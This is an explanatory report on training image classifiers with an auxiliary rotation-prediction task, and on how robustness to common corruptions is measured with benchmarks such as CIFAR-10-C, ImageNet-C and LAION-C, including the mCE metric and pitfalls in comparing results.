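# Self-supervised auxiliary training on source data and robustness to common image corruptions

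## The problem and the idea

In self-supervised auxiliary training, an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, learns a second task alongside classification. It learns to classify from pictures that people have labelled. The second task, such as telling which way up a photograph is, needs no human labels because its answers come from the pictures themselves. The method drew attention as a defence against image corruption in 2019, when researchers reported that classifiers trained this way coped better with noisy, blurred and foggy images, even though the training set contained none.

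Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.7% of clean test photographs correctly, but its accuracy averaged 72.3% on test photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage such as JPEG compression.

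Such degradations are called common corruptions. They come from cameras, weather and file formats, not from deliberate attempts to fool the classifier. The problem persists in larger models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six industry-scale models from OpenAI and Meta on nine categories of everyday image edits, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found that the models were generally not robust. *AR2* (2025) calls robustness to corruption an open challenge for convolutional networks, the older and still common design.

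### Source, target and the shift between them

Training a classifier assumes that the images it meets in use will resemble those it learned from. When they don't, researchers speak of distribution shift. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision*, give the usual definition, in which a model trains on data from one distribution, the source, but has to predict well on another, the target, which has the same set of labels. Source data therefore means only the ordinary labelled training images, and target data means images from the changed conditions the model meets after deployment.

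With corruptions, the shift is almost entirely in the pixels. Fog over a picture of a ship changes the image, but the correct label is still "ship". The distribution of images, P(x), changes, while the relation between image and label, P(y|x), stays roughly the same. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe this as a common assumption in their survey, *Domain Generalization*. The assumption must fail at some point, since enough blur makes any image unrecognisable.

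A shift does not have to be visible to raise a classifier's error rate. The makers of CIFAR-10.1 collected 2,000 new pictures, following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. People find the two sets equally easy to classify. But *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary classifier's error rate rose from 8.9% on the original test set to 17.4% on the new one.

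The obvious remedy is to train on corrupted images, but this helps mostly with the kinds of corruption included in training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on blurred and on noisy images. The blur-tuned copies improved on new blurred images and barely changed on noisy ones, and the noise-tuned copies showed the reverse. The benefit may not carry over even between two kinds of noise. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier found that training on Gaussian noise, which randomly disturbs every pixel, did not help with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Anyone using this approach therefore has to predict which corruptions will occur, and there are many possibilities.

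### Labels that come with the image

Self-supervision creates training tasks without human annotators. A program alters an image or hides part of it, and the network is trained to predict what was changed or hidden. The correct answer is already known because the program made the change. For example, researchers have trained networks to colour grey images or to predict the relative position of two patches from the same picture.

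The task that matters most here comes from Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*. They turned each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a convolutional network to identify the turn. This is classification with four classes, so guessing gives 25%. For an image x, the quantity that training drives down is

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r \in \{0^\circ,\,90^\circ,\,180^\circ,\,270^\circ\}} \log p\,(r \mid x \text{ turned by } r),$$

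where p is the probability that the network gives to the true rotation. The loss reaches zero only if the network is both certain and correct about all four versions.

Gidaris and colleagues argue that predicting an image's rotation teaches a network something useful because nobody can tell that a dog is upside down without first finding the dog and knowing how dogs usually stand. They supported this with maps of where the trained network's internal activity was strongest. The peaks fell on eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same regions as in a network trained on object labels.

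The rotation task works partly because a program can make quarter turns by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, which leaves no trace. Resizing an image does leave traces, and a network could learn to detect those and ignore the object. People also tend to photograph things upright, so there is usually one right answer about which way is up, except in pictures of only round objects. The number of angles matters a little. Features learned with four rotations classified CIFAR-10 objects with 89.06% accuracy, compared with 88.51% for eight rotations and 87.46% for only the upright and upside-down versions.

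Gidaris and colleagues wanted to reduce the need for labels, not to make networks robust to image corruptions. In one test, they trained the first two of a network's three blocks on rotations alone and only the last block on object labels. The network reached 91.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92.80% for the same architecture trained on labels throughout. Judged only as a way to save labels, the method has no use when a dataset is already fully labelled, but the 2019 work gave a reason to use it there too.

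### One encoder, two heads

Training on both tasks takes a network shaped like the letter Y. The lower layers, the shared encoder, turn an image into a list of numerical features. Above them the network splits into two heads, one for the object's class (the main task) and one for the rotation (the auxiliary task). In the version that Sun, Wang and their co-authors used, training solves

$$\min_{\theta_e,\,\theta_m,\,\theta_s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,l_m(x_i, y_i;\, \theta_m, \theta_e) + l_s(x_i;\, \theta_s, \theta_e)\Big].$$

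Here x is an image, y is its label, l_m is the loss on the main task, and l_s is the loss on the self-supervised task. The parameters θ_m and θ_s belong to the two heads, and each appears in only one term. The encoder's parameters θ_e appear in both, so each training step moves the encoder in a direction that compromises between the two tasks. Rotation prediction can affect how the network classifies objects only through this shared encoder. The second term doesn't include y because the rotation task generates its own labels. The rotation head can be removed after training, and the classifier then takes the same amount of computation to run as any other classifier of its size.

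The network can be split at different depths. For CIFAR-10, Sun, Wang and colleagues split a 26-layer network after the second of its three groups of layers, which left the rotation task a sizeable branch of its own. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues gave each task a single linear layer. They reasoned that a weak head can do little by itself, so the tasks have to share high-level features.

Gidaris and colleagues used rotation prediction differently, for pre-training. They first trained the network to predict rotations, then fine-tuned it (or trained a new top part) on the labelled task alone. This later training can undo what the network learned from rotations. Joint training, the subject here, trains on both losses together and then leaves the network fixed at test time.

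There is some evidence that the choice between two-stage and joint training matters. Sun, Tzeng and colleagues tried the two-stage recipe when adapting a classifier to a new kind of image and found almost no benefit. In *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Carlucci, D'Innocente and colleagues (2019) used a different auxiliary task, reordering shuffled pieces of an image, and tested on picture styles absent from training. A network pre-trained on jigsaws and then fine-tuned on object labels averaged 59.4% accuracy. The same kind of network pre-trained on object labels averaged 62.7%, and training it jointly on the jigsaw task raised that to 64.9%. Only this last gain, of about two points, isolates the effect of joint training, because the first network was also pre-trained differently.

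A measurement by Gidaris and colleagues may explain part of this. They trained a four-block network only on rotations, then predicted object classes from the output of successive blocks. Accuracy was 89.06% at the second block, 86.21% at the third and 61.73% at the fourth. They assume that the later layers specialise in rotation. Training with a labelled loss at the same time would presumably keep those layers useful for the main task. But these experiments all concern clean images or changes of style, so they bear on corruptions only by analogy. The two recipes can also be combined. For their experiments on wrong labels, Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained on rotations for 100 passes through the data, then trained on both losses for another 40.

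### Which data the network gets, and when

Rotation prediction needs no labels, so it can run on any image, including images from the target. This has led to three settings that are easy to confuse, because the network and the auxiliary task can be identical in all of them.

In the source-only setting, both tasks use the ordinary training images, and the model stays fixed after training. Zhou and colleagues would classify this as single-source domain generalisation, which they connect with research on robustness to image corruptions.

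Domain adaptation adds unlabelled target images to the training data. The network of Sun, Tzeng and colleagues learns object classes from labelled source images while it predicts rotations on both source and target images, and the shared task brings the features of the two closer together. This method requires target images in advance. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) notes that the resulting model is effective only on the particular distribution for which its makers prepared data. Zhou and colleagues give examples where such preparation is impractical, such as collecting data from each new patient beforehand or collecting street scenes in every kind of weather.

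Test-time training updates the network after the target images arrive. The standard procedure of Sun, Wang and colleagues starts with a jointly trained network. For each test image, it makes batches of randomly cropped and flipped copies, takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, classifies the image, and discards the update. An online variant takes one step per image and keeps the update, on the assumption that the next image comes from similar conditions. Test-time training also doesn't require anyone to predict the corruption, but the device needs enough computing power to keep training, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the tuning may take too long for real-time use.

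A source-only defence requires neither a forecast nor a sample of the corruption. Users deploy the same model they tested, and it gives the same answer for the same image regardless of what it processed before, which an online learner cannot guarantee. The extra computation occurs during training, where each image may go through the network in all four orientations. However, the network receives no information about the conditions it will face, and the training objective does not target corruptions such as noise or fog. Any benefit must therefore arise as a side effect, and experiments are needed to determine whether it exists and how large it is.

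Earlier work had suggested that such a side effect was possible. In *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*, Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015) built a network with one shared encoder and a separate output for each of several source domains (sets of images that differ in viewpoint or style). The network took an image from one domain and learned to reconstruct a counterpart in every domain. On handwritten digits rotated by various angles, with one angle held back for testing, a classifier using these features averaged 87.6% accuracy, against 83.9% with features from a standard autoencoder, which only reproduces its input. Part of the gain came from blanking out parts of the input during training; without that step the average was 85.7%. This differed from joint training in the present sense because the classifier was trained afterwards, and the method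 also used class labels to pair images across domains. Carlucci and colleagues (2019) came closer by training the jigsaw task and the classifier together, but they were targeting new styles, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, rather than damaged images.

### What "robustness" covers

Papers in this area use "robustness" to mean several properties, and a method can improve one of them while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

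This report is mainly concerned with accuracy under corruption, which is how often a classifier is right on noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded images of the classes it was trained on. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C and the larger ImageNet-C measure it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection concerns images that belong to none of those classes. A network trained on ten classes of objects will assign one of the ten even to a picture of a house number, and a detector should flag that picture as unfamiliar. Detection is usually scored by AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a familiar one, so 50% is chance. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model makes predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. A model can become less accurate in fog yet remain calibrated if its confidence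 falls to match.

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's accuracy on images altered by an attacker. The attacker can change each pixel only slightly, but searches for the change that raises the classifier's loss the most. A corruption can change the pixels far more, but it isn't chosen to fool the classifier. Robustness to wrong labels is how well a model classifies correctly labelled images after training on a set in which some images have the wrong label.

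In practice, improving one of these properties can worsen another. *PixMix* (2021), which introduced a method of altering training images, separately measured robustness to corruptions, robustness to adversarial attacks, calibration and anomaly detection. Every rival method in its main comparison did worse than ordinary training on at least one measure. Sun, Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial attacks. It did surprisingly well under some of the most severe noise, but it roughly doubled the error on clean images and did badly in fog.

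This is why the 2019 claim by Hendrycks and colleagues was striking. They reported that an auxiliary rotation task improved four of the five properties: accuracy under corruption (76.9%, up from 72.3%), adversarial robustness, tolerance of wrong labels and OOD detection. Clean accuracy hardly changed, which they gave as a reason others had overlooked the benefit. They don't list calibration among the gains, despite the "uncertainty" in the title. The method also varies by property. Only the corruption result comes from plain joint training with the rotation head unused at test time. The OOD detector keeps that head and includes its errors in the anomaly score, and the adversarial defence adds rotation prediction to adversarial training.

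## How corruption robustness is measured

Much of the evidence on whether an auxiliary task improves robustness comes from two sets of corrupted test images, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made both for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by adding simulated noise, bad weather and similar corruptions to the test images of existing datasets. CIFAR-10-C uses the small images of CIFAR-10, while ImageNet-C uses full-size photographs from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes.

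The fifteen corruptions fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph appears in 75 corrupted versions.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define the quantity they want to estimate as

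$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y) \sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

where f is the classifier, D is the distribution of ordinary images x with labels y, and C is the range of corruptions that occur in practice. This is an average over corruptions, not a worst case. Nobody knows how often each corruption occurs in the world, so the benchmark counts all fifteen equally. Impulse noise, which can come from bit errors, has the same weight as JPEG compression, which most people's photographs go through every day.

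### How a program damages a photograph

Most of the corruptions take only a few lines of code to implement. The machine-learning library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the original programs, with the settings for each severity level.

To add Gaussian noise, the program scales every colour value to between 0 and 1, adds a random number drawn from a bell curve, and clips the results to that range. The bell curve's standard deviation depends on the severity, and for full-size images it is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38. For JPEG compression, the program saves the picture at a quality setting that falls from 25 at severity 1 to 7 at severity 5, then opens it again. Pixelation shrinks the picture to between 60% and 25% of its width and then enlarges it.

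To simulate fog, the program builds a random cloud by starting from a coarse grid of points and repeatedly filling in the midpoints. Each new point gets the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, and the random amounts shrink as the grid becomes finer. The program then adds the cloud to the photograph and rescales the result to stay within the original range of brightness. Each image gets its own cloud, which is stronger at higher severities.

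The corruption settings are milder for CIFAR-sized images (32×32 pixels). At severity 5, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is less than at severity 2 in ImageNet-C, and JPEG quality falls only to 40. Milder settings make sense because small images have less detail to lose, but "severity 5" does not mean the same damage in the two benchmarks.

It is unclear how well robustness results on small images carry over to larger ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early draft of the benchmark paper, reported that tests on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich still released CIFAR-10-C, a 32-pixel benchmark that researchers use widely because it is quick to run. Given the draft's finding, it would be useful to test rotation prediction on larger images too.

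### Corruptions for testing only

The main rule is that researchers should not train classifiers on the fifteen test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well classifiers handle corruptions absent from their training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on other image collections, with other distortions such as uniform noise, and with the usual cropping and mirroring. Researchers who do train on the test corruptions should say so clearly.

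Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four validation corruptions for tuning methods, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation (colours made stronger or weaker).

Some results that the rule would exclude still appear on leaderboards. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, includes a network trained with Gaussian noise on half of each batch of images. Its entry has a note that Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

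### From 75 error rates to one score

A single average of the 75 error rates would be easy to compute, but some corruptions are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Write E for the percentage of images that a network misclassifies. For a classifier f and a corruption c at severities s from 1 to 5, the corruption error is

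$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen values. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better.

As an invented example, suppose a model misclassifies 20, 30, 40, 55 and 70% of foggy images at the five severities, and the reference network misclassifies 45, 55, 70, 80 and 90%. The model's error rates add up to 215 and the reference's to 340, so the model's corruption error for fog is 215/340, or 63%. It makes 63% as many mistakes as the reference, while its average error rate in fog is 215/5, or 43%.

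A model can score well on mCE simply because it is better at classifying everything, including clean images. Relative mCE removes this advantage by counting only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{f}_{s,c} - E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Relative mCE is again the average over the fifteen corruptions. (The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, but only subtracting the clean error at each severity reproduces its published values.) Suppose the model in the example gets 15% of clean images wrong and the reference gets 40% wrong. The extra errors are 215 − 75 = 140 for the model and 340 − 200 = 140 for the reference. The relative corruption error is therefore 100%, meaning fog adds the same amount of error to both networks, although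 the ordinary corruption error was only 63%.

ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE of 76.7% is also much better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0% is slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks had mostly become more accurate in general but hardly better at resisting corruption.

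The two scores can also improve together. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design, has a higher error rate on clean images (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but a lower mCE (73.4%) and a lower relative mCE (92.8%). Relative mCE is not sufficient on its own, however. A classifier that guesses at random is no less accurate on corrupted images, so it would score about zero, the best score a useful network could achieve.

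### The same model, several stories

Hendrycks and Dietterich list AlexNet's error for each corruption, from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise. Multiplying these by ResNet-50's corruption errors and averaging gives an ordinary error rate of about 61% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's robustness can therefore be correctly reported as an mCE of 76.7%, an average error of about 61%, an accuracy of about 39% or a relative mCE of 105%, so anyone comparing two papers has to check which measure each one uses.

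Average accuracy and mCE can rank methods differently, because dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet has low error. Suppose one method cuts the error on impulse noise by 6 points, another cuts the error on brightness by 4 points, and nothing else changes. The first method has better average accuracy, but the second has better mCE, because AlexNet's error is 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on brightness, and 4/56.5 is larger than 6/92.3.

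Some papers report only severity 5. In the fog example, this would lower the model's reported accuracy from 57% to 30% and raise its corruption error from 63% to 78%. It can also change which model looks better. Another model with errors of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% at severities 1 to 5 would have a slightly lower average error (42% against 43%), but its error at severity 5 would be ten points higher. Results at severity 5 measure robustness to extreme conditions, while the average over all five severities better reflects a mixture of mild and severe damage.

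Including the four validation corruptions in the average lowers AlexNet's error from 78.9% over the original fifteen corruptions to 78.1% over all nineteen, because the extra four are a little easier. This 0.8-point difference is small, but some of the gains that papers report are also small. If the developers tuned their method on the four validation corruptions, the results on those four are also no longer a fair test.

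The way the images are stored can also affect results. ImageNet-C consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage. The benchmark's project page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommends using these files rather than generating the corruptions anew, so that everyone tests on identical images. The page also warns about baselines. Its ranking gives one method, Patch Uniform, an mCE of 74.3%, only 2.4 points better than the standard ResNet-50. But the ResNet-50 that the method's developers started from scored 80.6%, so their own improvement was 6.3 points. An auxiliary task should therefore be judged by comparing two networks that differ only in whether they were trained with it.

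### When training resembles the test

Training images can resemble the test corruptions even when those exact corruptions are kept out of training. Many defences against corruption use data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, give the example of a program that shifts copies of an image sideways and overlays them. The result looks much like motion blur, and training on such images helped a network classify motion-blurred ones.

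Researchers used CIFAR-10 to test whether training on image edits that resemble a corruption lowers error on that corruption. They trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple edits. To compare edits with a corruption, they measured how each changed the features in the last hidden layer of a separate network, then calculated the distance from the corruption's typical effect to the nearest of 100,000 randomly sampled edits. Error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

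They used the nearest sample rather than the average one because a few similar training images are enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

If resemblance explains part of a good score, the score should fall on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and, for each dataset, kept the ten least like the originals to form ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar. They chose the severities so that ordinary training would give about the same error as on the original corruptions. They tested several augmentation methods, including AutoAugment, which combines edits chosen by an automatic search; Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches; and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image. The table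 shows the average error in percent.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 11.1 | 16.0 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix outperform ordinary training by nearly the same amount, 8.8 and 8.9 points. On the new corruptions, those advantages shrink to 1.1 points for Patch Gaussian and 5.3 for AugMix. Some of the robustness therefore carries over, but ImageNet-C scores cannot show how much.

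Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new sets were simply harder for any good model by testing five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as their architecture or more training data. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one did about the same, and one did about a point worse. This makes resemblance the more likely explanation for the losses in the table, although Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure misses some cases.

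The set-up also affects the result for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the table. Its error on ImageNet-C is 58.1%, about three points lower than the figure derived from Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for the same architecture. Mintun and colleagues used a different training recipe and generated the corruptions in memory, and these numbers don't show how much each change contributed to the difference.

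Rotation prediction is less exposed to this problem than augmentation with noise or blur, because the rotated images it adds to training do not look like any of the fifteen corruptions. This argument rests only on how the images look, and Mintun and colleagues did not test an auxiliary task.

### Real scenes and web-scale training

The programs behind ImageNet-C treat a photograph as a flat grid of pixels. Real fog hides a distant hill more than a nearby tree, and a moving camera blurs close objects more than far ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built twenty corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

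$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

I is the foggy image at pixel x, R is the clean image, and A is the atmospheric light. t is the fraction of light that gets through the fog, which falls with the distance d to the object, and β sets the thickness of the fog. Other corruptions in the set refocus the image on near or far objects, cast shadows from new lights, or move the camera so that one object partly hides another.

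The method requires the distance to each point in the scene. For datasets without this information, such as ImageNet, another network can estimate the distances from the photograph. Where a corruption has a two-dimensional counterpart, such as motion blur, Kar and colleagues matched the average strength of the two versions, so that a lower score would not just reflect heavier damage. They report that methods meant to improve robustness lost much of their performance on the new corruptions. Their main experiments used networks that estimate distances and surface orientation, so the results are weaker evidence about classifiers, which can often tolerate errors in the position of an edge.

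There is also evidence that the flat corruptions are realistic enough to be useful. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) compared training methods on ImageNet-C and on a collection of real blurry photographs. A combination of AugMix and another augmentation method, DeepAugment, had the lowest error on the real photographs and did well on ImageNet-C. The paper concludes that the simulated corruptions track real ones. But this test covers only blur, so it is weak evidence of whether artificial snow predicts performance in real snow. Mintun and colleagues note that another group reached the opposite conclusion with different datasets, and suggest that results carry over when the artificial and real corruptions look alike, which would explain both findings.

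ImageNet-C made sense as a test of unfamiliar conditions when networks learned from curated photographs, but large models now learn from images collected across the web, including blurred, noisy and heavily compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a web-scale training set. A good ImageNet-C score from a model trained on such data may therefore reflect exposure to similar corruptions during training rather than robustness to unfamiliar ones.

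LAION-C uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another redraws it as short vertical lines. Li and colleagues compared each benchmark with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the features of two image collections differ. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

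They also point to models' lower accuracy on LAION-C, but that alone would be poor evidence that the distortions are unfamiliar, since a distortion can also be hard because it destroys the object. To see how much information the distorted images retained, they trained a large vision transformer on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics, so most of these images can still be classified.

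The test has sixteen broad classes, so guessing gives about 6% accuracy. The best model reached 67.5%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet reached 19.9%. Nineteen people tested in a laboratory averaged 47.0%, and the best scored 55.2%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the best models have become better at handling unexpected images, and have not merely seen more corrupted ones. They suspect that models sometimes use the remaining background when the object is covered.

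This problem matters less for most experiments on joint training with source data. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain few images with heavy noise or artificial fog, so the original benchmarks still test roughly what their makers intended when a network is trained from scratch on one of these datasets alone.

### The best listed scores

In August 2025, two methods tied for the highest accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C list, at 92.78%. One was a group of networks with 95% of their connections removed, and the other was NoisyMix, which combines augmentation with noise injected during training. An ordinarily trained network scored 73.46% on the corrupted images and 94.78% on clean ones. The 76.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for rotation prediction in 2019 would beat only the bottom three of the 23 entries, though the networks and training recipes differ. The list had no entry dated later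 than 2022, so higher accuracy may well be possible now.

The lowest mCE on OpenCodePapers' *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* list in November 2025 was 28.2%, which corresponds to an average error of very roughly 22%. It was achieved by DINOv2, a 2023 model with 1.1 billion parameters that learned its features by self-supervision on a large collection of extra images. DINOv2 was still first on another list with the same title in June 2026. The newest entry on the OpenCodePapers list was from August 2024, so the list may be missing better results.

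Much of the gap between DINOv2 and an ordinary ResNet-50 comes from DINOv2's size and training data. The best mCE that OpenCodePapers lists for a network built on ResNet-50 is 49.95%, a 2024 result for a network that combines altered convolutional layers with an augmentation method. A separate list, *Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*, includes a lower figure of 22% from 2021. That list is meant for methods that are allowed to adapt to unlabelled target images, so the 22% is not a fair comparison for a network that has seen only source data.

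## Adding a rotation-prediction head

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method that changes only a few parts of ordinary training. They used a 40-2 Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with 40 layers and twice the standard number of channels in each. Its last layer calculates a probability for each class from a list of features called the penultimate vector. They added a second head that uses the same vector to calculate a probability for each of the four rotations.

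In a draft of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues say that the two tasks share the whole network up to this vector. Because the split comes so late, any information about the image's orientation must be in the features that the classifier also uses.

### One training step

Each step of joint training works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of 128 labelled photographs and randomly crops and mirrors them, as in ordinary training.
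2. It makes four copies of each photograph, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the batch grows to 512 images.
3. The shared encoder computes a penultimate vector for every image.
4. The class head predicts the object in the upright copy. The rotation head predicts the rotation of all four copies.
5. The program combines the losses from both heads into one number and adjusts the weights of the encoder and both heads to reduce it.

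Mirroring has to come before rotation. A photograph rotated by 90 degrees and then mirrored looks the same as a mirrored photograph rotated by 270 degrees, so the opposite order would produce wrong rotation labels.

The class head never has to classify a turned photograph during training. This detail becomes important when comparing the method with data augmentation.

Training on four copies of each photograph takes roughly four times the computation of ordinary training for the same number of steps, or about five times if the program processes the upright copy separately for each head. These are estimates from the procedure, as Hendrycks and colleagues give no training times.

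### The loss, with an example

For an image x with label y, the combined loss is

$$L(x, y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p(y \mid x)\big) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{4} \sum_{r \in \{0^\circ,\,90^\circ,\,180^\circ,\,270^\circ\}} \mathrm{CE}\big(r,\, p_{\text{rot}}(r \mid R_r(x))\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative natural log of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. R_r(x) is the image x rotated by r, and p_rot is the output of the rotation head. The weight λ sets how much the rotation task counts, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

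Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.7 to the correct class of a photograph. The class loss is −log 0.7, or 0.357. Suppose it also gives the correct rotation of the four copies probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.105, 0.223, 0.511 and 0.223, which average 0.266. With λ = 0.5, the combined loss is

$$0.357 + 0.5 \times 0.266 = 0.49.$$

The rotation task contributes 0.133 of this, or about 27%.

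The same numbers show how strongly each prediction affects the update. The network turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and for this function a small increase in the correct answer's score reduces −log p at a rate of 1 − p. The rate is 0.3 for the class. For each rotated copy, it is 1 − p multiplied by 0.5/4, which gives 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.025. The copy with the least certain prediction therefore has four times the influence of the most certain one. Together the four rates add up to 0.1125, a little over a third of the rate for the class. (These rates apply to the scores. The effect on the encoder also depends on the weights in each head.)

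Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 in their experiments on adversarial attacks and wrong labels. They don't repeat the value for image corruptions, but they say they kept the same optimisation settings, so λ was probably 0.5 there too. But for detecting unfamiliar images, they added up the four rotation losses without averaging them or multiplying by λ, which gives the rotation task eight times as much weight. In the example above, this would make the combined loss 1.42, with three quarters of it coming from rotations.

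### What happened on corrupted images

For the corruption experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues compared a network trained with the rotation task to one trained without it. Both used the same architecture and optimisation settings, which they describe as standard values. They tested on all nineteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and averaged over the five severities. Including the four corruptions meant for tuning is fair here because they did no tuning on them.

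| | Ordinary training | With rotation prediction | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 94.7 | 95.5 | +0.8 |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) | 72.3 | 76.9 | +4.6 |
| Gap between the two (points) | 22.4 | 18.6 | −3.8 |

The baseline does not look unusually weak, since the ordinary networks in Mintun and colleagues' tests and on RobustBench did only about a point better on the original fifteen corruptions.

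With the rotation task, the error rate on clean images fell from 5.3% to 4.5%, a 15% reduction, although Hendrycks and colleagues treat clean accuracy as essentially unchanged. On corrupted images, the error rate fell from 27.7% to 23.1%, a 17% reduction. The task therefore helped almost as much, proportionally, on clean images as on corrupted ones, and the clean gain looks small mainly because there were few errors left to remove. The network may have become a better classifier overall. If the clean gain was due to chance, however, the improvement is more specific to corruption.

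Later work gives some reason to doubt the gain in clean accuracy. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy under Varying Testing Environments?* (2021) uses the same kind of two-headed network to study how well a classifier performs in new conditions. One reason it gives for using rotation prediction is that the task does not degrade classification accuracy, which is a weaker claim than saying the task improves it.

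The gains on corrupted images were uneven. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points on Gaussian noise, 11.4 on frosted-glass blur, 8.9 on contrast changes, 8.9 on shot noise and 4.2 on frost. The average gain across all nineteen corruptions was 4.6 points, so the other fourteen gained about 3 points each on average. Accuracy fell only on JPEG compression, by a small amount.

Whether the method is worthwhile therefore depends on the images. It might gain more than ten points on images from a noisy camera sensor but nothing on heavily compressed ones. The average also counts gains on similar corruptions separately. For example, Gaussian and shot noise are alike, so a network that handles one better will probably handle the other better too.

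### One dataset and no reported repeats

Hendrycks and colleagues give neither an error bar nor a number of runs for the corruption results, although their main table on detecting unfamiliar images reports averages of five runs. Repeated runs matter because training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so two networks trained with the same recipe will differ somewhat.

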